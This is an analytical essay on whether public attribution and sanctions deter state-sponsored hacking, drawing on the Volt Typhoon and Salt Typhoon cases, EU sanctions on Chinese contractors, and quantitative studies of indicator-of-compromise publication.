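Persistent engagement means operating against adversaries continuously. *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) describes it as an effort to thwart hostile campaigns by constantly anticipating and exploiting weaknesses. In this strategy, exposure serves as a nuisance rather than a threat. When American officials upload a rival's malware to VirusTotal, a Google-owned database that security companies use, the rival has to replace it whether or not its government's reputation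 suffers. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much this burdens hackers.

The two men wrote in Lawfare that deterrence still suits armed conflict, and that persistent engagement is for competition below that level. They expect each side to learn the other's limits through repeated contact, without a treaty. IDA's *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* compares this process to the informal bargaining that the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling studied.

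By 2019 the idea was central to the strategy of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, according to *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019). Nye thought its supporters had set up a "false dichotomy". In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), he argued that an offensive doctrine can reinforce deterrence, and discussed American operations that officials said had stopped Russia from disrupting the 2018 congressional election. His argument seems right, because an operation that blocks an attack also gives the attacker a reason to expect trouble in the future.

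Other critics worried about the side effects of persistent engagement. A paper published by HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, warned that the strategy would probably provoke new kinds of retaliation and speed up the spread of hacking tools. A later Lawfare essay questioned whether constant contact would stay as stable as it had been for three decades if international crises multiplied.

The theory explains well why accusations do not stop espionage, since both sides would give up too much by stopping. It is much harder to use as a test of policy, because continued hacking fits the constant contact it predicts, and if rivals start to hold back, its supporters can credit tacit bargaining. Soesanto thought deterrence theory had otherwise made little progress by 2022 because scholars had no access to data on operations.

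### Attackers who want the credit

Publicly naming hackers works best when they want to stay hidden, but some want people to know what they did. Political scientists Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski tried to explain the difference in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (War on the Rocks, 2016). They argued that nearly all attackers have to prepare in secret, because a victim with advance warning could fix the flaw, but that whether to admit to the attack afterwards is a separate, political choice.

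Whether an attacker claims credit depends partly on whether it needs the victim to do something. A spy doesn't, so when Chinese hackers took the records of millions of federal employees from the US Office of Personnel Management, China had nothing to gain from admitting it and might have lost its access. But a state that wants to force a rival to change its policy can make its next threat more believable by taking credit for the last attack. It can do this publicly, to impress other countries as well, or privately, so that the victim can give in without losing face.

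Political hacking groups have more reason than states to claim credit, because they need to prove that they are capable and are harder to retaliate against. The Syrian Electronic Army, for example, put its logo on the websites it broke into. Blackmailers can get results anonymously. The hackers who told Sony not to release *The Interview*, a film about killing North Korea's leader, only had to show that they had stolen the company's data. The threat partly worked even though North Korea denied any involvement.

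Publicly naming an attacker can help it if it wants to intimidate people, because the publicity advertises its power. Naming may also put the victim under pressure to retaliate, which a private message would have avoided. Naming is more useful against an attacker that benefits from doubt about who was responsible. In an interview with Best in *Claiming credit for cyberattacks* (2018), Perkoski argued that Russia did better by not claiming responsibility for the hacking of the 2016 election, because the uncertainty made it harder for the United States to take a hard line. Convincing public evidence removes some of that protection, even if it doesn't shame the attacker.

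The part of this theory about private messages is very hard to check. A victim that has received such a message has every reason to pretend it doesn't know who attacked it, and Poznansky and Perkoski acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether the victim is pretending.

### Other reasons to name an attacker

Governments can have good reasons to name hackers even if they don't expect to deter them. Egloff points out that public attribution has different functions in the short, medium and long term. The familiar ones are warning victims, disrupting the attacker and setting norms. Preparing a joint accusation also gives allies practice in sharing secrets, and a successful case can help an intelligence agency defend its budget.

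Which of these aims is realistic depends on the strength of the evidence, the harm done, relations with the accused state and what the government can do next. The Dutch handled this well in 2018, when they waited nearly six months to announce that they had caught the GRU team in The Hague. Publishing the evidence gave away few secrets because they had seized it from the men, including a receipt for a taxi from the GRU's barracks to the airport in Moscow. If it had come from Dutch hackers inside the GRU's computers, publishing it would probably have ended their access.

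The delay also gave the Dutch, with Britain and the United States, time to gather support. Within a day, seventeen other countries, the EU and NATO had backed them in some form. The case was weaker as an attempt to set a norm, because the officers were trying to spy on an international organisation, as the National Security Agency has done to the United Nations. But it was a good opportunity to disrupt the GRU and to build a coalition after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, the former Russian spy, in Britain.

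Naming attackers also carries risks, whether or not it deters them. A public accusation shows the attacker what the defender can see, and it can prejudice a later trial or make it harder for the two governments to back down. It can also spread a tactic. Some observers think the attention given to Russia's influence operations encouraged Iran to expand its own. Regular accusations also make it normal for states to accuse each other. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, notes that Russia and China now do it too.

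### When a damaged reputation does not deter

These theories and the earlier cases suggest six conditions under which reputational damage will not deter a well-resourced state. Only one of these conditions follows entirely from a model.

| Condition | Why reputational cost fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated conduct | Other governments do the same, so they do not think much worse of the attacker | Argued from cases, such as SolarWinds |
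| Domestic approval of defiance | Leaders look strong at home when a rival accuses them | Argued from how some states want to be seen, with little direct evidence |
| Existing isolation | The state has little trade or goodwill left to lose | Argued from cases, mainly North Korea |
| High gains | The attack is worth more than blame costs | Derived by Edwards and colleagues: a vulnerable attacker that expects blame strikes if G is greater than l |
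| Cheap retooling | The attacker soon replaces what the report exposed, so reputation has to do all the work | Argued from cases, such as APT17 |
| Accusations without penalty | The attacker learns that nothing follows | Partly derived: blame that costs the attacker nothing cannot deter it. The learning is argued from cases |

The model by Edwards and colleagues only partly derives the last condition because its blame game is played once. It counts future effects as part of the loss from an empty accusation, so it cannot show an attacker growing bolder after the third or fourth one. The best evidence that attackers do grow bolder is Baumgartner's observation that exposed groups used to shut down at once but later stopped doing so.

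The first three conditions all make l small, but they do not always occur together. North Korea is isolated. China trades with almost everyone and still spies on a large scale, because most governments tolerate spying. This may be why China's 2015 promise covered trade secrets but not government secrets.

The theory that leaders gain domestic approval from being accused of hacking has the weakest support. Some states may well welcome an accusation, but Russia, the obvious candidate, has consistently denied hacking other countries. If its leaders gained from the publicity, they would probably deny it less often.

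## Chinese intrusions into infrastructure and telecoms after repeated naming, 2023–2026

Like Russia, China denies hacking other countries, but in late 2024 a Chinese official reportedly hinted otherwise in a private discussion with American officials about Volt Typhoon. This Chinese group had broken into networks at American ports, water utilities and airports. The United States and its allies have publicly accused Volt Typhoon many times since 2023. Since 2024 they have done the same with Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group that spies on telecoms companies. If repetition makes accusations more effective, the effect should be visible in these two cases.

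### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exposed Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's first intrusions to mid-2021, on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, such as a war over Taiwan.

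The main penalty was technical disruption of KV-botnet, a network of thousands of hacked routers that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its attacks. American agencies disrupted the botnet around the end of 2023 with help from Lumen, an American telecoms company whose researchers had been tracking it.

Lumen's *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) describes the system that replaced the botnet. To reach a target, the hackers break into several devices, such as home routers and office equipment, and pass their traffic from one to the next. They use each chain for a single intrusion, often stay inside for only a few hours or minutes, then erase their tracks and abandon the chain. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko (*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, 2026) that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes. The system is hard to disrupt "because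 there isn't one network to take down".

The takedown of KV-botnet cannot have given the hackers the idea for Silent Train, although the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, suggests that it did. Lumen first saw steady Silent Train activity in November 2023, shortly before the first action against KV-botnet. The takedown probably made the hackers rely on Silent Train more, since activity rose after a second action. Microsoft's report in May 2023 is more likely to have prompted them to build it, because six months may well be long enough to build such a system, but a careful group might have built one anyway.

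Over three years Lumen warned hundreds of victims, including telecoms companies, defence contractors and water and energy suppliers. The investigations that followed uncovered at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth. *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Cisco's researchers also linked malware that stole keys from one of the company's networking products to servers overlapping with Silent Train. A group that uses up four or five zero-days on a campaign evidently still thinks the campaign is worthwhile. But Lumen's observations start only in 2023, and Horka warned that they were not a complete census, so we can't tell from them whether Volt Typhoon hacks more or less than it did before anyone named it.

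Lumen did much of this work without publicity. It told victims and government agencies what it saw and kept watching, so the hackers got less of the feedback on their methods that worried Evron and Raz.

By late 2026 there was no sign that the campaign had ended. Bamber and Shelley's September entry dates it from mid-2021 to the present. Earlier that year, American and foreign authorities warned of a widespread shift in how Chinese groups used hidden networks of hacked devices. DiMolfetta's sources said the Silent Train operation had also affected Energy Department facilities.

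### The meeting in Geneva

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a half-day meeting in Geneva the previous December between Chinese officials and members of the outgoing Biden administration. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) summarizes the report, saying that Wang Lei, a top cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. The Lokmat Times noted that China had usually blamed criminals for such attacks or called the claims exaggerated. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* says the Americans were startled.

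It is unclear how much Wang admitted. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a former American official who called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and China's foreign ministry rejected the story as a "distortion of facts".

Siebens and colleagues pointed out that access to a victim's systems can work as a threat once the victim knows about it. American officials thought the intrusions were meant to deter support for Taiwan, according to SC World's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*. If they understood Wang correctly, China was making use of its own exposure, and Microsoft and the Five Eyes had in effect conveyed its threat by publicizing the intrusions.

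Exposure still hurts the intruder, because defenders close the backdoors they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has secret access to 100 utilities and a public report helps defenders shut it out of 40, leaving it with 40 fewer ways to cause damage in a war. American leaders now suspect that other backdoors remain. If that makes them more cautious over Taiwan, China may prefer having the remaining 60 to having 100 that they don't know about. It would benefit most if the Americans were certain it had access but couldn't find it.

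China probably did not plan to be exposed in 2023 but found a use for the publicity afterward. Horka described "considerable effort" that served only to make the group's operations hard to discover and trace, which intruders who wanted attention would be unlikely to make. Horka also told Zetter that they were copying documents about military operations, and spying works better when it goes unnoticed. Making the point in private also put less pressure on the Americans to retaliate.

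Publicity may also have drawn other states' attention to the method. Lorna Mahlock, an American cyber commander, expected others to imitate Volt Typhoon (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says*).

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's hacking became public in the autumn of 2024. The group had broken into at least nine large American telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The hackers targeted the phones of top politicians, including Donald Trump, who was running for president.

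American officials called it one of the worst cases of cyber espionage in recent history. Like SolarWinds, it was harder to condemn than sabotage, because the United States spies too. American spies had reportedly monitored Angela Merkel's phone when she was Germany's chancellor.

In January 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company it accused of direct involvement. That August, agencies from thirteen countries published a technical advisory naming Sichuan Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies.

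Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Salt Typhoon still has access. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that their networks were clear. In August 2026 a House of Representatives committee reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space and network links in the United States, although regulators had tried to push them out of the market. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bipartisan committee tied the carriers' continued presence to the hack.

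That is weak evidence about the hackers, since a carrier's network can lie on the route to a hostile server just because it carries other people's traffic. *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports a similar objection from Li Yan, a Chinese security researcher. Li said that published analyses by Cisco, Microsoft and others showed the hackers got in through known flaws and stolen accounts, and that nobody had demonstrated that the Chinese carriers' equipment helped them. Li works for an institute in Beijing and is hardly neutral, but the objection is reasonable.

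Defenders can act on known flaws and stolen accounts. Gallagher found that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had commissioned a report in June 2022 that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, and then kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. He may be too confident. One weakness in the report was in SS7, an old system that phone networks use to communicate with each other. According to a former official, it helped the hackers only with some early reconnaissance, and they got into the networks by other means. Wyden's point is still a good one, because exposing a weakness can lead to repairs.

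### Penalties for contractors

China's intelligence services buy much of their hacking from private companies. In principle, a company is easier to hurt than a ministry, because it needs customers and banks, and its employees may want to travel.

On 16 March 2026 the EU sanctioned two Chinese companies, Integrity Technology Group and i-SOON, and an Iranian one, Emennet Pasargad. Integrity Technology Group has ties to the hacking group Flax Typhoon, and none of the three companies was sanctioned for Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon. The EU had already sanctioned a Chinese company, Tianjin Huaying Haitai, which it linked to APT10, in its first round of cyber sanctions in July 2020, although EU Cyber Direct's *The Risk of Making Offensive Cyber the New Shiny Silver Bullet* describes the 2026 listing as the first of Chinese companies in the state's hacking industry.

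The EU sanctioned Integrity Technology Group about fourteen months after the United States did, and eighteen months after the Five Eyes issued a warning about it. EU Cyber Direct questions whether sanctions this late can deter, and suggests they may serve other purposes, such as building agreement among 27 governments. The EU has imposed cyber sanctions only five or six times in seven years, on a total of 19 people and seven organisations.

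There is little public evidence that sanctioned firms have lost business or staff, and EU Cyber Direct offers no figures. Integrity Technology Group trades on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes accounts, but a fall in its revenue could just as easily come from cuts in Chinese government spending. The effect of the EU's sanctions on i-SOON would be even harder to isolate, because its internal files had already leaked in February 2024 and American prosecutors had charged eight of its employees in March 2025.

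When the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Emennet Pasargad in 2021, it said that the company had already been under sanctions as Net Peygard Samavat and had changed its name to evade them. A contractor whose main customer is its own government can easily change its name, because that customer still knows who it is. In the earlier inequality, the company with customers held back because it had so much to lose if named, but that reasoning fails when the customer asked for the hacking.

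Taking away a contractor's equipment may work better. On 26 August 2026, American authorities seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026), QTFY, a state-sponsored group working for the company Nanjing Xinjiuwei, ran both platforms. QTFY's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that QTFY sold its services to the Chinese government and others.

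*Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), which Lumen published the same day, describes a "quartermaster" that finds ways into networks and hides traffic for Chinese spies. When several groups rent the same equipment, one seizure can interrupt them all. But Volt Typhoon resumed work very quickly after losing its botnet, and QTFY's customers may also find a replacement.

### Sanctions and the trade truce

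The United States has been less willing to penalise the Chinese state itself. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted a plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, because it did not want to endanger a trade truce the two presidents had agreed that autumn. The report relied on unnamed officials, and the administration may have had other reasons for halting the plan.

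This is nearly the reverse of 2015, when Xi had a state visit to protect and the threat of sanctions beforehand helped to produce China's promise on commercial hacking. Ten years later, the Americans were the ones who risked losing a truce, and China had shown that it could restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Economic dependence can restrain the victim as well as the attacker. Arguments for entanglement tend to leave out this possibility.

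In a smaller example from the telecoms industry, American regulators proposed in January 2026 to bar carriers from connecting their networks to those of the big Chinese companies. Chen notes that the trade group representing AT&T and Verizon, both victims of Salt Typhoon, opposed ending the Chinese carriers' right to connect.

### How often governments accuse together

Hechler thought joint accusations more likely to restrain a state, but they are uncommon. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026), forthcoming in *Contemporary Security Policy*, found twenty joint public attributions between 2015 and 2025, or just under two a year. Early cases were mostly about disruptive Russian operations, but Chinese espionage and intrusions into infrastructure became more prominent from 2023.

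The study counts four kinds of joint attribution:

- several governments publish their own statements at the same time
- an alliance or regional body, such as NATO or the EU, endorses an accusation
- agencies from several countries issue technical advice that names the attacker
- governments combine the accusation with joint action

Endorsements are the most common of the four, but joint technical advice, such as the Five Eyes' warning about Volt Typhoon, has become more frequent. Such advice is probably the most useful, since network administrators can act on it even if Beijing ignores it.

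EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* found no joint attribution in 2025 for an incident that targeted the EU. EuRepoC is a European research group that keeps a database of hacking incidents, which the study of twenty cases also used. The group blames a lack of coordination in the face of complex threats. The finding may partly depend on how EuRepoC defines joint attribution. In May 2025 the Czech government accused the Chinese group APT31 of hacking its foreign ministry, and the EU and NATO both issued supporting statements that look a lot like endorsements of the accusation.

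EuRepoC recorded fewer incidents that year than in 2024, but they affected more EU targets. It describes the EU as heavily targeted by groups linked to Russia and China. Counts of accusations mainly measure what governments are willing to say together. The shift in accusations towards China after 2023 could mean that China was hacking more, that investigators were finding more of it, or that Western governments had become more willing to complain about spying.

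### China's denials and its own accusations

China publicly says that the United States accuses it without convincing evidence and is itself the worst offender. Its foreign ministry has responded to the Salt Typhoon accusations by telling the United States to stop blaming the victim, launching its own cyberattacks around the world and abusing sanctions.

China has also adopted the American practice of publicly naming those it accuses of hacking. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for three people who they said worked for the US National Security Agency and had hacked the Asian Winter Games, held in the city that February. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, starting in 2022 by exploiting flaws in employees' phones.

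These accusations came with less publicly verifiable evidence than Mandiant or American prosecutors had usually offered, but they are not implausible, because the NSA's job is to spy on foreign networks. They also make it easier for third countries to treat state hacking as a quarrel between two powers that both do it. China's decision to start naming individuals suggests that it sees some benefit in doing so, if only with audiences at home and in countries that distrust the United States, but not that it expects the NSA to stop.

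### The case for patience

The political scientist Gil Baram thinks it is a mistake to judge accusations one at a time. In *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), Baram argues that governments have failed for more than two decades to agree on what states may do in cyberspace, and that public attribution offers another way to set the rules. When a government makes an accusation, it signals that it considers the conduct unacceptable. As more governments do this in similar cases, the practice becomes established and can gradually shape what states expect of each other, even if no single accusation changes anything.

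Baram illustrates the argument with Iran's attack on Albanian government systems in July 2022. Albania blamed Iran that September and cut off diplomatic relations, and the United States and other allies supported it. Such a strong and united response is unusual in this field. Within days, Albania reported another attack, this time on its border police, and blamed Iran again. The second attack is consistent with Baram's view that the effect builds up slowly, but it shows how little protection the victim gets in the meantime.

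An essay in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint American and Chinese collection, raises a problem with the idea that accusations have a cumulative effect. American accusations vary in their timing, wording, spokesman and penalties, so the accused state can easily conclude that the motive is political, and it learns little about which conduct brings a response. The halted plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security would be a good example. The essay also takes the growing number of serious incidents as a sign that public attribution does not work. That argument is less convincing, because the number might have grown faster without attribution.

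So far, the record since 2023 supports Baram on how accusers behave, since more of them are joining in and objecting to more kinds of hacking. It gives no sign that China has accepted the rule. Three years may be too short for a norm to develop, but Baram's argument doesn't say how long that should take, so continued hacking can never count against it. A fairer test would be whether China starts to avoid certain targets, such as the water companies that were among Silent Train's victims, while continuing to spy on others.

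The essay in Levite and colleagues' collection recommends private talks instead, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other at sea, sometimes with fatal results. The agreement set out which actions were dangerous and had officials meet every year to review complaints, and the harassment mostly stopped. But both navies wanted to avoid accidental collisions, and Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American utilities are deliberate. When American and Chinese officials talked privately in Geneva, the Americans came away thinking they had heard a threat.

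## Measurements of what publication does to attackers, 2020–2026

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are only two groups, and famous cases may not be typical. Since 2020 a few researchers have tried to measure the effects of publication more systematically. The largest study covers almost 250,000 indicators of compromise, but it measures only whether attackers stop using servers and files after a security company lists them. Nobody has yet measured on a similar scale whether states mind being named.

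### A year of government network records

US Cyber Command began uploading foreign hackers' malware to VirusTotal in 2018, partly "to impose costs" on them. In theory, hackers who must keep replacing exposed tools and servers may eventually become less willing to attack. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, tested the first step, whether publication makes hackers abandon their servers. If it does, a server's address should turn up less often in network traffic after it is published.

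The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, wanted to study indicators that governments publish, but there were too few, so they used the feeds of two leading security companies. Customers pay for these feeds and load them into systems that raise an alarm when a listed address or file appears. In just under a year, one company published 12 million indicators and the other 224 million.

An organisation that monitors several government networks checked the indicators against its traffic records for 356 days, from September 2023 to September 2024. It found 1.04 billion matches, which the researchers call sightings. The organisation kept its records for a year, so the researchers could see whether a server had been active before either company listed it. Most earlier studies had looked only at activity after listing.

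To reduce false alarms, they kept only indicators that the companies were confident about, removed known harmless scanners, and counted only sightings within 50 days before or after publication. This left 248,261 indicators with at least one sighting. Only 19.0% of them appeared after publication. Hackers seemed to have abandoned the other 81% by the time customers received the warning. Only 1.2% appeared for the first time after publication, so a customer could have caught all of that activity as it happened.

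One company supplied nearly all the indicators that matched. Activity on its indicators peaked about 30 days before it published them, so its customers would have found most of the intrusions only by searching old records. The other company was quicker, and its indicators were typically last seen two days before publication, but only 893 of them matched anything. It mostly published fingerprints of malicious files, which network monitors rarely detect now that most traffic is encrypted.

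### Comparing each indicator with itself

Bouwman and colleagues recorded whether each indicator appeared on each day, which gave them about 25 million observations. They estimated the effect of publication with a fixed-effects regression, which compares each indicator with itself at different times.

In an invented example, a busy server appears on 40 of the 50 days before publication and 38 of the 50 days after it, while a quiet server appears on 4 days before and 2 days after. Comparing each server with its own past, as the regression does, shows that both became 4 percentage points less likely to appear on a given day. Someone who instead compared the busy server after publication with the quiet one before it would wrongly conclude that publication makes servers more active. The regression also removes changes that affected all indicators on the same date, such as a drop in traffic on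 a public holiday.

In the main result, publication was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the chance that an indicator was sighted on a given day. That is noticeable, because the average indicator appeared on only 12.7% of days. But publication explained only about 8% of the variation over time in whether an indicator appeared.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on how many days the researchers counted.

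| Days counted on each side of publication | Indicators | Fall in the daily chance of a sighting | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87,339 | 10.3 points | 1.8% |
| 50 (main result) | 248,261 | 3.2 points | 8.1% |
| 100 | 154,333 | 15.4 points | 5.8% |
| 150 | 54,696 | 9.6 points | 4.3% |

All four results show a fall, and Bouwman and colleagues do not consider them substantively different. But the largest is almost five times the smallest, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. A simpler regression for the 50-day window, which did not compare each indicator with itself or adjust for the date, gave a fall of 16.1 points.

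### Why the fall may not be an effect of publication

Sightings were already declining well before publication and would probably have kept declining without it. Security companies list a server because somebody has seen hackers using it, and hackers eventually abandon every server. Suppose they use each one for 20 days, and a company notices it on the tenth day and publishes its address 30 days later. Every server would be active before publication and unused afterwards, even if the hackers never saw the published address.

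The regression cannot correct for this because each server ages on its own schedule. It removes only lasting differences between servers and changes that affect all of them on the same date.

Defenders could also have caused part of the fall. If staff on the monitored networks saw an alert and cleaned an infected computer, the computer would stop contacting the hackers' server, even if the hackers kept using that server against other targets. Bouwman and colleagues did not know whether staff had investigated the alerts.

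The study may also have missed a real effect of publication. The company with the 30-day delay told customers when some of its indicators had appeared on free public blocklists, and those dates were also about 30 days before it published them. Some hackers may have left because of the blocklists, in which case the study dated their exposure a month too late. Or the addresses may have been added to the blocklists then because that was when they were most active.

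### Little direct cost, or an expected one

Bouwman and colleagues offer two interpretations of the early departures. One is that these feeds do attackers very little direct harm, because attackers lose nothing when a company publishes the address of a server they have already abandoned.

The other explanation is that attackers leave early because they expect exposure. Spammers already do this because they learned that email providers would block their servers. An earlier study found that they used 66% of their addresses for only one day. If other hackers also expect exposure, publication does make their work harder, because they have to keep replacing equipment before it is exposed. Everybody would benefit from that, including organisations that don't buy the feeds.

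Volt Typhoon's habit of discarding a chain of hacked devices after one intrusion fits this explanation, but a careful intruder would also change servers to avoid discovery by the victim, even if nobody published anything. One way to distinguish the two motives would be to check, using many years of records, whether hackers replaced their servers faster as publication became more common.

Ninety-two newly registered web domains fit neither interpretation well. The feeds listed them, they appeared on the monitored networks, and half were still appearing there 28 days or more after publication. Bouwman and colleagues thought these domains more likely than most indicators to be malicious. The domains' owners do not seem to have stopped using them before publication or soon after, although 92 domains are too few to say much about hackers in general.

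The study also provides less evidence about state hackers than its setting suggests. Bouwman and colleagues expected state hackers to dominate because the networks belonged to governments, but the companies had labelled only 16 of the matched indicators as espionage and 516 as financially motivated. The rest, over 99%, had neither label. About 99% of the matched indicators were internet addresses, which hackers can replace easily, so losing one would set them back much less than losing a tool that took a year to write.

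Most importantly, the study does not measure damage to a government's reputation, because a foreign ministry does not have to answer questions when an address appears in a paid feed.

### Eight groups over several years

To learn what happens to a group after it moves to new servers, researchers have to follow the group itself instead of counting servers. Nine postgraduates did this for the 2020 study from Columbia SIPA. A manager at Standard Chartered had proposed the project because the bank wanted to understand the threat to its industry. The students chose seven well-known groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and one criminal group. They used public sources to build a timeline of each group's attacks and exposures, then asked experts in industry, government and universities whether the exposures had made a difference.

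The students studied disclosures of tools, methods or the hackers' identities, so their study covers losses that the Delft researchers could hardly observe. They left out disclosures that contained only internet addresses, domain names or file fingerprints, because they thought these hurt attackers too little.

The students concluded that disclosures often cause a group trouble in the short term but generally do not stop it or disrupt it for long. Bouwman and colleagues summarise the study as finding that no group ceased operations because of disclosures, but the students' own summary lists two exceptions, APT1 and APT10, which they say ceased after wide publicity and American criminal charges.

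Neither exception is well established. The students call APT1 "a clear case" of lasting disruption caused directly by disclosures, but they observed only that recognisable activity ended. The unit could have carried on unrecognised, and Xi's crackdown on the army took place in the same years. APT10's members were charged only in late 2018, and the students finished in spring 2020, a short time for concluding that a group has gone for good.

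Their timeline for APT1 also includes evidence against the idea that exposed equipment becomes useless. In March 2014, more than a year after Mandiant's report, the security company ThreatConnect found APT1 activity on web domains that the report and other publications had already exposed. Either the hackers had not bothered to replace the domains or they expected some victims not to have read the report.

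The choice of groups may make disclosure look less effective than it is. The students picked notorious groups with a long record of exposure, and a group that gave up after it was first exposed would rarely become notorious. They also listed seven factors that might make a disclosure hurt a group more, including whether the group writes its own tools, whether a government or a company exposes it, and how much publicity the case gets in the attacker's own country. These factors are sensible, but eight groups are far too few to tell which ones matter.

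### The EU's measures and the number of attacks

EuRepoC, a project that runs a database of cyber incidents, described the August 2025 working paper *EU Cyber Posture: Why Cyber Deterrence does not work (yet)* as an empirical analysis of how deterrence measures relate to the growth in cyber incidents. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, lists the paper on its project page, *European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)*.

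EuRepoC had earlier catalogued 243 measures that EU bodies took between October 2017 and May 2023. Its *Right Thoughts Right Words Right Actions* (2024), a study of the EU's diplomatic responses to hacking, says it was not intended to assess the measures' general effectiveness. Bendiek and Bund (2025), in *Das Janus-Prinzip*, called the effect of those responses highly disputed and pointed out that most of the EU's measures depend in practice on someone first attributing the attack. This limits how often the EU can act, and so how much evidence there is on whether its measures work.

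The conclusion in the working paper's title fits most of the cases since 2013, but a rise in attacks cannot prove it. Governments take more measures when there are more attacks, so the two numbers would rise together even if every measure prevented some attacks.

### Problems with counting incidents

Comparisons like this also need a reliable count of attacks. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* is one of the more careful attempts, with 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Its researchers collect public information from more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts. The data omits operations that nobody discovered or that victims kept secret, which is a serious gap for espionage because spies try to avoid detection.

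A public accusation can also change what share of attacks investigators discover. Suppose a group breaks into 100 organisations a year and investigators discover 10% of the intrusions, so they record 10. After a government publicly names the group, the group cuts back to 70 intrusions a year. But more victims are now searching for it, so investigators discover 20% and record 14. The accusation seems to have increased the group's hacking, even though intrusions fell by 30% because of it.

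The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the group still carries out 100 intrusions but switches to tools that halve its chance of discovery, the recorded number falls from ten to five, and the accusation appears to have worked although it prevented nothing. Both sets of numbers are invented, but investigators have seen defenders search harder after a report and hackers switch tools.

A study of supply-chain attacks could even get opposite results depending on whether it counts operations or the targets they affect. EuRepoC recorded 211 operations against EU targets in 2024 and 179 in 2025, a fall of 15%, but the number of targets affected rose 9%, from 357 to 388. EuRepoC links the difference to attacks on suppliers and digital service providers, which reach many organisations at once. In August 2025, for example, a breach of Miljödata, which provides systems to Swedish local government,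 affected around 200 municipalities and regions.

Counts of published reports are even less reliable. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,509 reports on hacking groups, most of them linked to states, from three online collections. The yearly number fell by nearly two-thirds, from 207 in 2020 to 74 in 2023, but much of that fall probably reflects how diligently people updated the collections rather than a drop in state hacking. Over those years, one collection shrank from 226 reports to 21 while another grew from 10 to 42. (The three overlap, so their totals add up to more than 207.)

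Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues also found that hacking campaigns often coincided with elections, wars and other crises. Governments tend to make accusations at such times too. If a group becomes less active a few months after an accusation made during an election, the cause may be the accusation or the end of the election.

### Publishing in random order

A better study would choose at random which indicators to publish and which to hold back. The two sets would then be alike, on average, in age and everything else, so any later difference between them would almost certainly come from publication. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that security companies are best placed to run such an experiment, but note that a company would have to withhold warnings from customers who could use them.

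A company with a backlog could avoid most of this problem by randomising the order of publication. Suppose it publishes urgent warnings immediately and has 2,000 other indicators waiting, of which its staff can check 1,000 a week. It draws lots to decide which 1,000 to check and publish first. If hackers are still using 200 of the published indicators and 300 of the waiting ones at the end of that week, publication has reduced use by about 10 percentage points. No customer would have waited longer than the backlog required.

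Randomizing by hacking campaign would be better still than randomizing by individual indicator. A group that sees one of its servers in a feed may abandon all of them, including those the company has not yet published. Use of published and unpublished servers would then fall equally, and publication would seem to have had no effect. However, the sample would be much smaller, because 2,000 indicators may come from only 40 campaigns.

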